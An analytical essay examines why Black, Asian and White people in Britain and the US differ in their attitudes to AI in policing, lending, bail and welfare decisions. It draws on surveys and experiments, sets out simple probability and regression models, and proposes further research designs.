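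The Crime Survey has also tended to find that Asian people have about as much confidence in the police as White people. Yet Asian respondents were 13 points more concerned than the public about police facial recognition. If the two groups trust the police about equally, general trust cannot explain this difference. A more specific distrust might. For example, one Muslim woman in the ICO's focus groups feared that biometric technology always points to Muslims as terrorists. A survey of confidence in local police may miss what some Asian communities think about counter-terrorism.

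The explanation fits better in the United States, where Pew Research Center found that Black and White adults differed widely on whether police would use facial recognition to monitor minority neighbourhoods more often and whether they would make more false arrests. Officers choose where to use the technology, so extra monitoring could happen even if the software never made a mistake. False arrests can result from errors by the software or the police.

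### Why the correlation is not proof

In the example, distrust makes people less supportive, but the effect could also run the other way. Someone who learns that the police have been scanning shoppers may trust the police less. A third factor could also affect both. For example, a general dislike of authority might make a person wary of the police and of surveillance, even if neither attitude influenced the other.

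The example also assumes that people with the same level of trust are equally supportive, whatever their ethnicity. About three-quarters of the Home Office respondents were White, so the support figures mostly reflect White people's views. A Black respondent who trusts the police "somewhat" may have more reservations than a White respondent who gives the same answer.

Experiments can rule out some of these possibilities. Hobson and colleagues asked people to read about a policing decision, and randomly varied whether an officer or an algorithm made it and whether crime then fell. People who read about an algorithm's success tended to trust the decision more, and those who trusted the decision were more supportive of police using algorithms in general. Reading about a success probably caused the greater trust, because the researchers randomly assigned who read about one. It is less certain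 that trust caused the support, because the researchers did not control how much each person trusted the decision.

A more direct test would change the institution and keep the technology the same. Researchers could describe one camera system to a large sample and tell a random half that the police run it and the rest that an airport does. If distrust of the police causes the ethnic gap, the gap should be much smaller in the airport group. The system's purpose would also have to be the same in both groups, since people may prefer checking passports to searching for suspects.

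### The white male effect

Research on other hazards suggests approaching the gap by asking why some White people worry so little. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, surveyed 1,275 White and 214 non-White Americans. White men saw much less risk than White women did, while non-White men and women gave similar answers. Researchers came to call White men's lower perception of risk, compared with everyone else's, the white male effect.

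In *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) attribute the earlier result mainly to about 30% of White men, who rated the risks as very low. Most White men's ratings were not unusual. In the paper's own national survey, White men again differed from other groups, but the differences between groups were more complex than the first study suggested.

One explanation is that people who feel vulnerable, or have experienced discrimination, see the world as more dangerous. *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk* (Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic, 2004) tested this with a telephone survey of 1,192 Americans in 1997–98. Respondents rated the risk from 19 hazards, including nuclear waste, pesticides and street drugs. They also answered six questions about vulnerability, such as whether they often felt discriminated against, and four about whether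 minority communities suffer more from pollution.

About half of non-White respondents said they often felt discriminated against, compared with about a fifth of White respondents. People who felt this way gave higher average ratings to all 19 hazards. The difference was small for familiar hazards such as motor vehicles and largest for environmental hazards such as nuclear waste and chemical plants.

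Vulnerability and beliefs about injustice seem to explain only part of the white male effect, accounting for more than half of the racial difference in perceived risk but little of the difference between men and women. When the researchers took these factors into account, the effect of race fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on a standardised scale, while the effect of gender fell only from 0.28 to 0.24. Among people who scored high on both factors, White men were no longer noticeably less worried than others, though this group included only 34 White men.

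These results probably exaggerate how much vulnerability explains, because some of the questions are almost about risk itself. One of the six was whether respondents had very little control over risks to their health. Someone who agrees is likely to rate health hazards as serious, even if discrimination has nothing to do with it.

Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, accept that feeling powerless plays a part, but argue that the least worried White men are defending their way of life. These men tend to be hierarchical, meaning comfortable with differences in rank and authority, and individualistic, meaning they want people to look after themselves without much interference. Evidence that industry is dangerous threatens activities that give such men status, so they are inclined to dismiss it.

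A study of 1,800 people found that, as predicted, the effects of race and gender on perceived risk depended on cultural outlook. Hierarchical and individualistic White men can be more worried than others about some risks. For example, they are especially likely to see high taxes on business as harmful to society (Cultural Cognition Project, 2012). On this account, which group appears most fearful depends on which dangers a survey covers.

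The two explanations are compatible, since one is mainly about why some people worry and the other about why some do not. Both could also be partly wrong, because neither study tested whether changing people's experience of discrimination or their cultural outlook would change their view of risk.

The original white male effect does not appear in British attitudes to police facial recognition. White men and White women were about equally comfortable with it in the ICO survey, and men were more likely than women to oppose it in the Home Office survey. The ethnic gap in these attitudes is therefore unlikely to be due to White men being unusually comfortable with the technology.

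Cultural outlook may still matter, because people who value authority tend to think well of the police. *Who Trusts the Algorithm?*, a study presented in August 2026, surveyed 952 people recruited online about 13 police uses of AI. Conservatives supported all 13 more than others did. Racial and ethnic minorities were less supportive of facial recognition and predictive policing, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for political orientation and other characteristics.

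The vulnerability explanation fits attitudes to credit scoring less well. It predicts that Black and Hispanic Americans would worry more than White Americans about an automated finance score, but in Pew's 2018 survey they were considerably more likely to call it fair. The cultural explanation at least allows for such reversals. For example, White Americans might have seen a company's use of their personal data as an intrusion on their independence, but nobody appears to have tested this.

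### Whether affected groups distrust AI in general

Black and Asian people in Britain seem to be less wary of AI in general than the public, which weakens another possible explanation, that some ethnic groups are more wary of AI whoever uses it. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, Black and Asian respondents were more likely than the public to see benefits in general-purpose chatbots, driverless cars, robotic care assistants and mental health chatbots.

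Most of these are products, usually from companies, that people could choose to use. By contrast, police facial recognition and AI in welfare decisions, which worried Black respondents more than the general public, give authorities power over people who cannot easily refuse. One would expect this pattern if distrust of those authorities were the cause.

But the two kinds of technology differ in other ways. A person can close a chatbot that gives a bad answer, whereas a false match may lead to an arrest. People might object to AI that judges them and like AI that helps them, even if they trusted the police and technology companies equally. Black and Asian people in Britain are also younger on average than White people, which could help explain their enthusiasm for chatbots.

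The chatbot and policing figures are also not exactly comparable, since one measures perceived benefit and the other measures concern. Still, the difference in direction is strong evidence against a general fear of AI, because a group with that fear would be unlikely to see more benefit than average in four quite different uses.

General wariness is a better explanation for people on low incomes, who were less likely than the public to see a benefit in nearly all of the eight uses. For example, 48% thought robotic care assistants would be beneficial, against 55% of the public. They were also more likely to be uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives (68% against 63%). But fewer of them were concerned about general-purpose chatbots (42% against 47%).

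### What people think a fair algorithm should do

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) found that people's attitudes to an algorithm depend heavily on how it treats different groups, which suggests that they aren't judging only the institution using it. Of the 1,193 Americans recruited online, about half read about an algorithm that helped companies decide whom to interview, and the rest read about one that helped courts decide whom to release on bail.

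The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four descriptions of an algorithm. A "fair" algorithm treated similar people equally regardless of group. A "discriminatory" one favoured historically privileged groups, and an "affirmative" one favoured groups that had suffered discrimination. The fourth description did not mention how the algorithm treated different groups. Participants then rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, and how much they trusted and supported it.

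People of all races and political views tended to rate the fair algorithm well and the discriminatory one badly. How the bail algorithm was described accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its fairness ratings. People disagreed mainly about the affirmative algorithm. In hiring, liberals trusted and supported it more than conservatives did, with no significant racial difference. For bail, non-White participants rated it about as highly as the fair algorithm, while White participants rated it about as badly as the discriminatory one.

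Lima and colleagues think these disagreements arise because people differ over who is marginalised. White participants in the bail study were less likely than others to name racial minorities when asked which groups in their country were historically marginalised, and liberals named more groups than conservatives did. These results fit their explanation, but the main analysis compares the beliefs and ratings of whole groups, so it does not show that believing racial minorities are marginalised leads a person to rate the affirmative algorithm more highly.

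The experiment also included an attempt to change how people saw the institution. Some participants first read two paragraphs about how companies or courts had discriminated against marginalised groups, and still did. This had no significant effect on their ratings of any of the algorithms. If distrust of an institution readily spread to its tools, one might have expected the algorithm trained on its past decisions to seem less fair. But two paragraphs may be too little to change a long-held view, and many participants probably already knew about the discrimination.

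White and non-White participants gave similar ratings when the description did not mention how the bail algorithm treated different groups. Pew, by contrast, found that Black adults were more likely than White adults to consider a parole score unfair. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size, because only about 50 non-White people would have read that description, fewer than half of them Black.

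### Whether trust in banks explains the credit results

If distrust of the police makes Black people more worried about police AI, the lack of a clear gap in worry about credit scoring could mean that they trust lenders about as much as other people do. But in the Consumer Reports survey, Black Americans gave priority to reducing bias, which indirectly suggests that many of them do not think lenders treat people fairly.

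Black Americans could trust lenders moderately less than others do without a survey detecting a gap in comfort with automated lending. Suppose that people who distrust lenders are 31 points less comfortable with automated lending than people who trust them, the same as the difference in support for police facial recognition in the Home Office survey. If the share of people who trust lenders were ten points lower among Black Americans than among others, the gap in comfort would be only about three points. The difference in trust would have to be at least 16 points to produce a gap of five points, about the smallest that the Consumer Reports survey could reliably detect.

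Distrust might also have less effect in lending than in policing, because people can apply to another bank but cannot choose which police force patrols their street. Distrust of loan officers could even make an algorithm more attractive.

The reversed gap of 20 points in Pew's 2018 survey is harder to explain through trust. If trust in business affected answers to that survey as strongly as trust in the police affects support for facial recognition, the share who trust business would have to be more than 60 points higher among Black adults to produce the gap, which is not credible.

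To find out whether trust in lenders helps explain attitudes to AI in credit scoring, researchers would need to ask a large sample of each ethnic group how much they trust their bank and how they feel about a specific AI lending decision. They should ask about banks separately from online lenders and credit card companies, because someone who trusts their bank may not trust a company that offers loans through an app.

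## Comparison with human decision-makers as an explanation

Someone who distrusts loan officers has a reason to welcome software that would make the decisions instead, even if they also doubt the software. Surveys that measure only worry about an algorithm can miss this, because they don't compare it with the person who would otherwise decide. A group that expects bias from people could be the most worried about an algorithm and also the keenest to use it.

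Experiments support part of this explanation. Reminding people of racial inequality makes them more willing to let an algorithm decide, and the effect seems to be stronger for Black participants. But in most of these experiments people still tend to prefer a human, and none shows that Black Americans would choose an algorithm over a loan officer.

### A simple model

Let A be the probability, in a person's view, that an algorithm would treat them unfairly, and let H be the same probability for the human who would otherwise decide. The person favours the algorithm when A is lower than H.

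| | A (algorithm) | H (human) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 0.3 | 0.1 | Human |
| Group Y | 0.4 | 0.5 | Algorithm |

Group Y sees more risk in the algorithm than group X does, but still prefers it to the human. Group Y would therefore appear more worried than group X in a survey question about the algorithm alone, but more favourable to the algorithm in a question about whether it or the human would be fairer. The difference between the groups would reverse even though nobody's views had changed.

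People may also like or dislike automated decisions for reasons other than unfairness, such as wanting a chance to explain themselves. If this makes a human preferable by an amount k, a person favours the algorithm only when A + k is lower than H. If k is 0.2, group Y would also prefer the human, because A + k is 0.6 and H is 0.5. The explanation therefore requires H to exceed A by more than k.

The model easily explains why two different questions could produce opposite gaps, but it explains the contrast between policing and credit less well. In Britain, the same people rated both uses of AI on the same scale, and the question did not mention a human alternative. Comparison with human decision-makers can explain the different results only if respondents had a police officer or a bank employee in mind anyway. That is an assumption, but a plausible one, because it is hard to say whether AI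 would improve loan decisions without thinking about how banks make them now.

### Choosing between a human and an algorithm

The largest direct comparison is Bansak and Paulson's *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (2024). They published their analysis plan, then surveyed 9,030 US adults between May and July 2022. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, chosen to match the population on characteristics such as race, income and education.

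Each respondent considered either bank loans or the release of defendants before trial, and chose between two decision-makers ten times. A third of respondents always chose between a human, either a judge or a bank manager, and an algorithm. For each decision-maker, respondents saw the rate of crime by released defendants or of default by borrowers. They also saw, separately, the shares of low-risk White people and low-risk minority people whom the decision-maker wrongly jailed or refused a loan. The researchers set these figures at random, so humans and algorithms performed equally well on average.

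People were still 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose a judge than an algorithm, choosing the judge about 54% of the time. For loans, they favoured the human by 4.3 points. When the researchers asked which did better in the real world, people's answers were in line with their choices.

| | Pretrial release | Bank loans |
|---|---|---|
| Thought algorithms were both fairer and better at keeping crime or defaults low | 33% | 38% |
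| How often these people chose the algorithm | 56% | 54% |
| Thought humans were both fairer and better at keeping crime or defaults low | 40% | 30% |
| How often these people chose the human | 63% | 59% |

This is roughly what the model predicts, although the table combines beliefs about fairness with beliefs about effectiveness. The researchers also asked about beliefs after the ten choices, so some people may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their choices. People who favoured humans followed their beliefs more closely than those who favoured algorithms, which suggests that k is above zero.

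Respondents rated algorithms more favourably against bank managers than against judges. In lending, more people thought the algorithm was superior and fewer thought the human was. These differences are too large to be due to chance in a survey of this size, and they fit the idea that the comparison with humans helps algorithms more in credit than in criminal justice. But the results describe the public as a whole rather than the communities most affected, and they concern judges rather than police officers.

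Bansak and Paulson break down the preference for humans by political party but not by race. In the pretrial scenario, it was 12.7 points among Republicans and 4.5 among Democrats. They do report that respondents, on average, gave more weight to wrongful decisions about minority people than to those about White people, and that this difference was particularly large among non-White respondents.

In the loan scenario, non-White respondents' priorities also shifted slightly. The default rate mattered more to them when they judged a bank manager, and wrongful refusals of minority applicants mattered more when they judged an algorithm. One might have expected the reverse if they saw algorithms as a way to avoid biased managers. The shift did not appear in the pretrial scenario, so it may not mean much.

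The results also raise doubts about explanations based on unfairness alone. In the pretrial scenario, respondents valued closing a 20-point gap between the White and minority error rates about as much as lowering both rates by three points. A majority would have supported an algorithm with a crime rate eight points below a judge's, but no reduction in the gap between the groups would have won majority support by itself. Respondents had to work out the gap from the two error rates, which may have made it easier to ignore. However, people with more education, or who took longer over the survey, gave it no more weight than others did.

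The data are public, so other researchers could calculate the preference for human decision-makers by race. If about one in eight respondents were Black, nearly 200 Black respondents chose between a human and an algorithm in each scenario, and each made ten choices.

### Reminding people of inequality

If the model is right, making people think about human bias should raise H and so make algorithms more attractive, especially to people the bias would harm. Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) tested this in four studies with 2,819 people (*Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*). Participants imagined having severe COVID-19 symptoms while hospitals were short of equipment. They could go to a hospital where a doctor decided which patients had priority, or to one where an algorithm did. Half, chosen at random, first read about inequality in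 infections or deaths.

Three of the studies took place in the United States. In studies 1 and 3, participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm). In study 4, they chose a hospital.

| | No mention of inequality | Inequality mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Black participants | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| Study 1, White participants | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Study 3, Black participants | 2.05 | 2.60 |
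| Study 3, White participants | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| Study 4, Black, Latino and Indigenous participants choosing the algorithm | 21% | 33% |
| Study 4, White participants choosing the algorithm | 17% | 20% |

In studies 1 and 3, Black and White participants had almost identical preferences until they read about inequality. A survey that does not mention human bias could therefore find no racial gap, even if one would appear once people thought about human decision-makers. This may be relevant to credit, where most questions describe the algorithm but not the loan officer.

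The evidence that the reminder affects Black people more is weaker than it appears in the table. The difference between the groups' reactions was statistically significant in study 1 but not in studies 3 or 4. In studies 1 and 3, but not study 4, the text also mentioned evidence that White doctors under-diagnose Black patients, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, including one on whether the text had mentioned inequality. With everyone included, the overall effect of the reminder was no longer significant in studies 3 or 4.

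In the remaining study, 416 students in Singapore read about the high infection rate among low-paid migrant workers. Only students who placed themselves lower on the social ladder became more favourable to the algorithm. This supports the idea that the reminder matters more to people who feel disadvantaged, although none of the students belonged to the group they had read about.

Even after the reminder, most people did not want the algorithm. Black participants in study 1 moved only to the middle of the scale, and two-thirds of the minority participants in study 4 still chose the doctor.

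None of these studies was about credit, so applying them to lending is an inference. In study 3, the reminder of bias seemed to work partly by reducing Black participants' respect for doctors' authority, and most people probably start with less respect for loan officers than for doctors. That could make an algorithm more attractive from the start, or could mean a reminder would change little because people already expect bias.

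*External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) reports seven experiments in which people who blamed inequality on external factors became more favourable to algorithmic decisions, in recruitment as well as healthcare. The experiments had 961 participants in total, fewer than 140 each on average, and concerned economic inequality rather than race.

### Preferring an algorithm for other reasons

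People can also prefer an algorithm without fearing human bias. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports an online experiment in which participants earned money from a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, and were then put in pairs. They could ask for either a person with no stake in the outcome or an algorithm trained on other people's decisions to divide each pair's earnings.

More than 60% of participants chose the algorithm. In some versions, the human decision-maker could learn which painting each participant had picked earlier, and so favour someone with similar taste. This possibility of bias made no clear difference to how many participants chose the algorithm, although more should have chosen it if fear of bias explained the preference.

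This is good evidence that a majority can prefer an algorithm when H gives them no particular reason to. It is weaker evidence about race, because the possible bias concerned taste in paintings, and few people have been treated badly over that. Someone whom a bank has treated badly may respond very differently to the possibility of bias. Participants were also slightly more satisfied with decisions made by a human, whatever the decision was, so people who prefer an algorithm beforehand will not necessarily like the result.

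A loan experiment suggests that people hold algorithms to a stricter standard after seeing them make mistakes. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*, showed 179 Americans the same ten loan applicants, with predictions of whether each would repay. Half the participants read that the predictions came from a credit analyst, and half that they came from a statistical model. Every participant saw four wrong predictions, each that an applicant would default when the applicant had repaid. Some participants saw two mistakes about men and two about women, while others saw all four about women.

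Participants rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's, by about a third of a standard deviation, although the predictions were identical. They were also less willing to see their own bank use the model, by about half a standard deviation. The ratings clearly differed only after the first mistake, and they differed more when the mistakes were biased against women. In the final ratings, participants rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model.

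The same evidence of bias seems to raise A more than H. This counts against the comparison explanation, because an algorithm could lose its advantage over a biased loan officer after a few publicised errors. But the experiment tested reactions to sex bias, and the researchers deliberately avoided applicants' names that might suggest an ethnic minority, so the results do not show how Black participants would react to racial bias. Women, the affected group here, gave ratings similar to men's, but only about 80 women took part.

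In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, however, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found across eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. The two findings are compatible because outrage usually involves blaming someone for their motives, and a person can think a biased model unfit for use without being angry at it.

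### The comparison in policing

An algorithm faces a weaker comparison when the human alternative is a police officer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans to rate the fairness of decisions in three areas, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). In the policing scenario, the decision depended on predictions of violent crime in different parts of a city. Each participant rated only one way of making the decisions, but did so in all three areas.

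| Who decides | Predictive policing | School admissions | Placing refugees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Human who always makes their own assessment as well as using the software's | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Human who usually relies on the software | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Software alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

A human had a clear advantage over software in school admissions, and a smaller, less certain one in placing refugees. There was no difference in policing, mainly because participants thought a police officer would be less fair than the other officials. The model predicts this result when H is high. The result also weakens the argument that the comparison favours algorithms in credit but not in policing, because policing was the area in this experiment where software compared best with people.

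The study's Black participants, who were 26% of the sample, rated the decisions as fairer than other participants did, apparently in part because they expected the decisions to be more accurate. On a seven-point scale of accuracy, their overall average was 5.65, compared with 4.75 for everyone else, a difference of 0.90 points. For decisions by software alone, the averages were 5.34 and 4.68, a difference of 0.66. If Black participants had seen software as a way to escape biased officials, the difference should have been larger when no official was involved.

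These figures combine all three areas. The sample was unusual because participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and nearly four in five had a degree. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach do not report the policing results by race, although their data are public. Each way of deciding would have had only about 100 Black participants, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than about 0.6 points between a police officer and software.

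A study of traffic enforcement supports the comparison explanation more directly. *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (Miller and Keiser, 2021) examined whether people's views of automation depend on whether officials share their background. *Humans or Machines*, a conference paper on the experiment, describes a mock news story about a city choosing between a police officer and an automatic camera to stop drivers running a red light. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, Black participants preferred the camera when they saw a picture suggesting that the police department had too few Black officers.

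The picture changed what participants knew about the police but not what they knew about the camera, so in the model's terms it raised H and left A unchanged. This is the clearest sign that a minority group may prefer a machine because of who the human alternative is, and it comes from policing, where Black respondents are usually more worried about technology.

H also differs between officers. In *Officer diversity may reduce Black Americans' fear of the police* (2023), Black Americans were less afraid of mistreatment by officers who were not White, and by female officers. A Black resident might therefore prefer a diverse police force to software, even if they would prefer software to an all-White force.

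### What borrowers did during the pandemic

Experiments with imaginary choices may not predict what people do when they need money. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program gave small businesses about $800 billion in loans through private lenders. The government guaranteed the loans, so lenders had almost no reason to worry about default, but they still decided which firms to serve.

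Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* that Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. *Racial Disparities in Access to Small Business Credit*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely than other firms to borrow from fintech lenders, after allowing for factors such as postcode, industry and loan size.

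Much of the evidence suggests that banks were less willing to serve Black-owned firms, so where those firms borrowed may not show whether their owners preferred a machine to a banker. Howell and colleagues found that when traditional banks automated their processing of these loans, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. If the owners had simply been avoiding banks, a behind-the-scenes change in how banks handled paperwork would not obviously have brought them back.

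Automation also made small loans cheaper to process and let banks lend in more places. Both changes would help Black-owned firms even if no banker was biased. *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that these firms were least likely to get their loans from small and mid-sized banks, where personal judgement had the most influence.

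Preference may still have played some part. Howell and colleagues concluded that racial differences in how firms applied and whether they already had a bank relationship could not fully explain the pattern, but these differences may explain some of it. An owner who expected a bank to refuse might have gone straight to an online lender. To separate preference from access, researchers would need to see which offer owners accepted when they had similar ones from both kinds of lender.

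The program is also a poor guide to attitudes to credit scoring. The government carried the risk, so lenders did not need to predict who would repay. They mostly used automation to process applications faster, not to judge applicants. Studies of ordinary mortgages, where risk matters, give less reason to think that automated lenders treat minorities better.

### Replacing a person or giving them a tool

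These findings may be reconcilable if attitudes depend on whether the technology replaces the human decision-maker. A lending model can replace a loan officer's discretion, while facial recognition usually leaves the police officer in place with another tool. A group that mainly fears the human decision-maker should therefore mind lending models less than facial recognition. This replacement hypothesis is not an established finding, but the model shows how it could work.

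Suppose that software can treat someone unfairly with probability A and a human with probability H, and that the two are independent. If the software replaces the human, the chance of unfair treatment is simply A. If the human stays and uses the software, a person escapes only when neither treats them unfairly, so the chance of unfair treatment is 1 − (1 − A)(1 − H). With the same invented groups as before, the results are:

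| Expected chance of unfair treatment | Group X | Group Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software replaces the human | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Human uses the software | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

The groups' opinions of the software are the same in both rows, but the gap in expected unfairness is more than three times as large when a human uses it. A survey about concern that mentioned no alternative could therefore show a large gap in policing and a small one in credit.

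Some evidence fits this explanation. Black participants in the traffic study chose a camera that would take over an officer's job. People may also welcome technology that restrains officers without replacing them. In experiments reported in *Officer diversity may reduce Black Americans' fear of the police*, body-worn cameras reduced fear of the police among both Black and non-Black people. Unlike facial recognition, which helps officers identify people, these cameras record what the officers themselves do.

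The calculation assumes that software can only add to the unfairness of a human decision, but participants in the predictive policing experiment rated an officer who combined software with their own judgement as fairer than one who relied on judgement alone. They may have expected the software to correct the officer's mistakes. The hypothesis holds only if Black participants see this differently from the sample as a whole, and the published results do not show whether they do.

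Black respondents in Britain were also more concerned than the public about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, which could replace a caseworker's discretion just as a lending model replaces a loan officer's. And the hypothesis cannot easily explain the reversed gap that Pew Research Center found in 2018, because the survey described both the finance score and the parole score as helping people make decisions.

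The distinction is not always clear. Bank staff may review a model's decision, and a live facial recognition camera partly replaces an officer's choice of whom to approach. Two people could reasonably disagree about whether the camera limits officers or gives them more power.

Existing data could provide a first test. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked whether AI would be less likely than bank staff, or than the police, to discriminate. If comparison with human decision-makers explains the ethnic gap, Black respondents should be more likely than others to say yes about lending, but not about policing. *Who Trusts the Algorithm?* asked about 13 police uses of AI. Sorting these by how much discretion each leaves to the officer could show whether minority respondents are less supportive mainly of those that leave the most.

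A more convincing test would be a new experiment in which researchers describe a lending model that either makes the decision or advises a bank manager, and a traffic system that either issues fines automatically or suggests which drivers an officer should stop. They would randomly assign Black and White participants to one of the four descriptions and ask how unfair they expected the software, the human and the whole arrangement to be. If the hypothesis is right, the racial gap should be larger whenever a human keeps control, in lending as well as in policing. If the gap were large for both traffic systems and small for both lending systems, the hypothesis would be wrong, and something about policing itself would have to explain the gap.

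Such an experiment would need roughly 1,600 Black and 1,600 White participants to reliably detect a racial gap that was ten points wider when a human kept control, averaged across lending and policing.

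## Income, politics and other differences between groups

Besides having been treated differently by the police and lenders, Black and Asian people in Britain are younger on average than White people and more likely to live in cities and on low incomes. If young people, city dwellers or poorer people worry more about AI regardless of ethnicity, a survey will show a gap between ethnic groups even if people of similar age, location and income agree.

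Differences like these probably account for a few points of the ethnic gap in attitudes to police facial recognition but, judging by the published figures, they seem too small to explain most of it. The main survey on American finance has a different problem, because adjusting for political party may have removed a racial gap from its results.

### How a gap can arise when similar people agree

Suppose that in each of two ethnic groups, 60% of poorer people and 40% of richer people are concerned about a system. The groups differ only in the share of their members who are poor.

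| | Group A (invented) | Group B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are poorer | 30% | 60% |
| Concern among poorer members | 60% | 60% |
| Concern among richer members | 40% | 40% |
| Concern in the whole group | 46% | 52% |

The bottom row is an average weighted by income:

- Group A: (0.30 × 60) + (0.70 × 40) = 46%
- Group B: (0.60 × 60) + (0.40 × 40) = 52%

The groups' levels of concern differ by six points, although people with equal incomes are equally concerned. The share of poorer people differs by 30 points between the groups, and concern differs by 20 points between poorer and richer people, which together produce the six-point gap (0.30 × 20 = 6).

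A characteristic can therefore create a gap between ethnic groups only if it is linked to attitudes and is more common in one group than the other. In the Home Office survey, men were more likely than women to oppose police facial recognition, but every ethnic group is roughly half male, so sex explains almost none of the ethnic gap. The gap a characteristic creates is also smaller than the difference in concern between people who have it and people who don't. With incomes as unequal as in the example, poorer people would have to be 60 points more concerned than richer people to produce an 18-point ethnic gap.

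Differences in income can also hide a difference in concern between groups. Suppose instead that 60% of group A and 30% of group B are poorer, and that at each income level the share of people who are concerned is six percentage points higher in group B. Overall, 52% of each group would be concerned, so a comparison that ignored income would find no difference.

### Age, education and place

In the Home Office survey, people aged 55 and over were significantly more likely than others to support police facial recognition, while people under 35 and graduates were more likely to oppose it. Under-35s found live facial recognition cameras less acceptable in every location the survey asked about. Graduates found them less acceptable at protests and in everyday places such as residential streets. The researchers did not adjust the ethnic differences for age or education, and *Public attitudes to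 police use of facial recognition technology* cautions that "other variables may better explain" them.

Age may explain some of the difference in attitudes between ethnic groups. In the ICO survey, 72% of people aged 76 and over agreed that society benefits from police use of facial recognition, compared with 56% of those aged 18 to 35. If one ethnic group had 20 percentage points more people aged 18 to 35 than another, and 20 points fewer aged 76 and over, this 16-point gap between age groups would put the ethnic groups roughly three points apart. Real differences in the share of people aged 76 and over are smaller. Age could therefore explain part of the five-point gap in comfort between Black and White respondents in the same survey, but little of the 18-point gap in concern that the Ada Lovelace Institute found.

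Employment and place seem to matter even less. Among people who were unemployed or unable to work because of long-term sickness or disability, 47% agreed that society benefits, compared with 61% of full-time workers. If one group had ten percentage points more people out of work for these reasons than another, its level of agreement would be only about 1.4 points lower. In cities, 11% of people disagreed that society benefits, compared with 7% in suburbs, so even a large difference in where people live would have a small effect.

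White respondents to the Home Office survey were more likely than others to accept retrospective searches. Education is unlikely to explain this difference, one of the clearest between ethnic groups in the survey, because age was the only other characteristic the researchers linked to acceptance.

WCCSJ, a Welsh research centre on crime and social justice, asked 2,155 people about retrospective facial recognition and found that ethnicity was the biggest indicator of difference in their views. In the survey, 51% of non-White respondents were concerned about privacy, compared with 38% of White respondents. There was a similar gap, 65% against 50%, on whether police might extend the technology beyond its original purpose. If no other characteristic divided people by as much as 13 points on privacy, no single one could explain the ethnic gap, though several together could.

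### Ethnicity and income in the same model

Regression can account for several characteristics at once. In this case, it estimates how a person's score differs, on average, with each characteristic while the others stay the same:

net benefit score = a + b₁(Black) + b₂(Asian) + b₃(low income) + … + error

Each term in brackets is 1 if it describes the respondent and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b₁ is therefore the estimated difference between a Black respondent and one who is neither Black nor Asian but matches on everything else in the model.

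The Ada Lovelace Institute fitted this kind of model to each of the eight uses of AI in its 2024 survey. The outcome was the net benefit score. Besides the two ethnic groups and low income, the model included:

- being 65 or over
- sex
- having a degree
- digital skills
- awareness of the technology
- feeling informed about the pace of technological change
- whether technology makes society better or worse

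People on low incomes had significantly lower scores for most uses. Black respondents leaned towards concern about most uses, except large language models and mental health chatbots, but these differences were not statistically significant once the model included the other characteristics. Asian respondents were more positive than others about most uses, but not facial recognition. Men scored higher than women for nearly all the technologies. People who thought technology was improving society scored higher for all eight technologies.

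The Institute's report shows the size of these differences in a chart. Sippy and colleagues published the numbers from their own model of the same survey. Their model included political values in place of awareness, sex and attitudes to technology.

| Difference in net benefit score | Black respondents | Asian respondents | Higher income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | −0.36 (0.16) | −0.39 (0.09) | +0.24 (0.05) |
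| Welfare assessments | −0.20 (0.21) | +0.16 (0.12) | +0.35 (0.07) |
| Loan assessments | −0.03 (0.19) | +0.05 (0.11) | +0.16 (0.06) |
| Cancer diagnosis | −0.16 (0.17) | −0.22 (0.10) | +0.27 (0.05) |
| Large language models | +0.69 (0.19) | +0.28 (0.11) | +0.17 (0.06) |
| Mental health chatbots | +0.47 (0.23) | +0.38 (0.14) | +0.15 (0.08) |
| Robotic care assistants | +0.18 (0.21) | +0.51 (0.13) | +0.23 (0.07) |
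| Driverless cars | +0.09 (0.22) | +0.25 (0.13) | +0.26 (0.07) |

*Standard errors are in brackets. The ethnic comparisons are with people who are neither Black nor Asian, and the income comparison is with people on £1,500 a month or less.*

On these figures, income seems to explain little of the ethnic gap in attitudes to AI in policing. Even if low incomes were 30 percentage points more common among Black respondents than among others, that would lower their average score for facial recognition by only 0.07 (0.30 × 0.24). The estimated ethnic gap among people in the same income band is five times as large.

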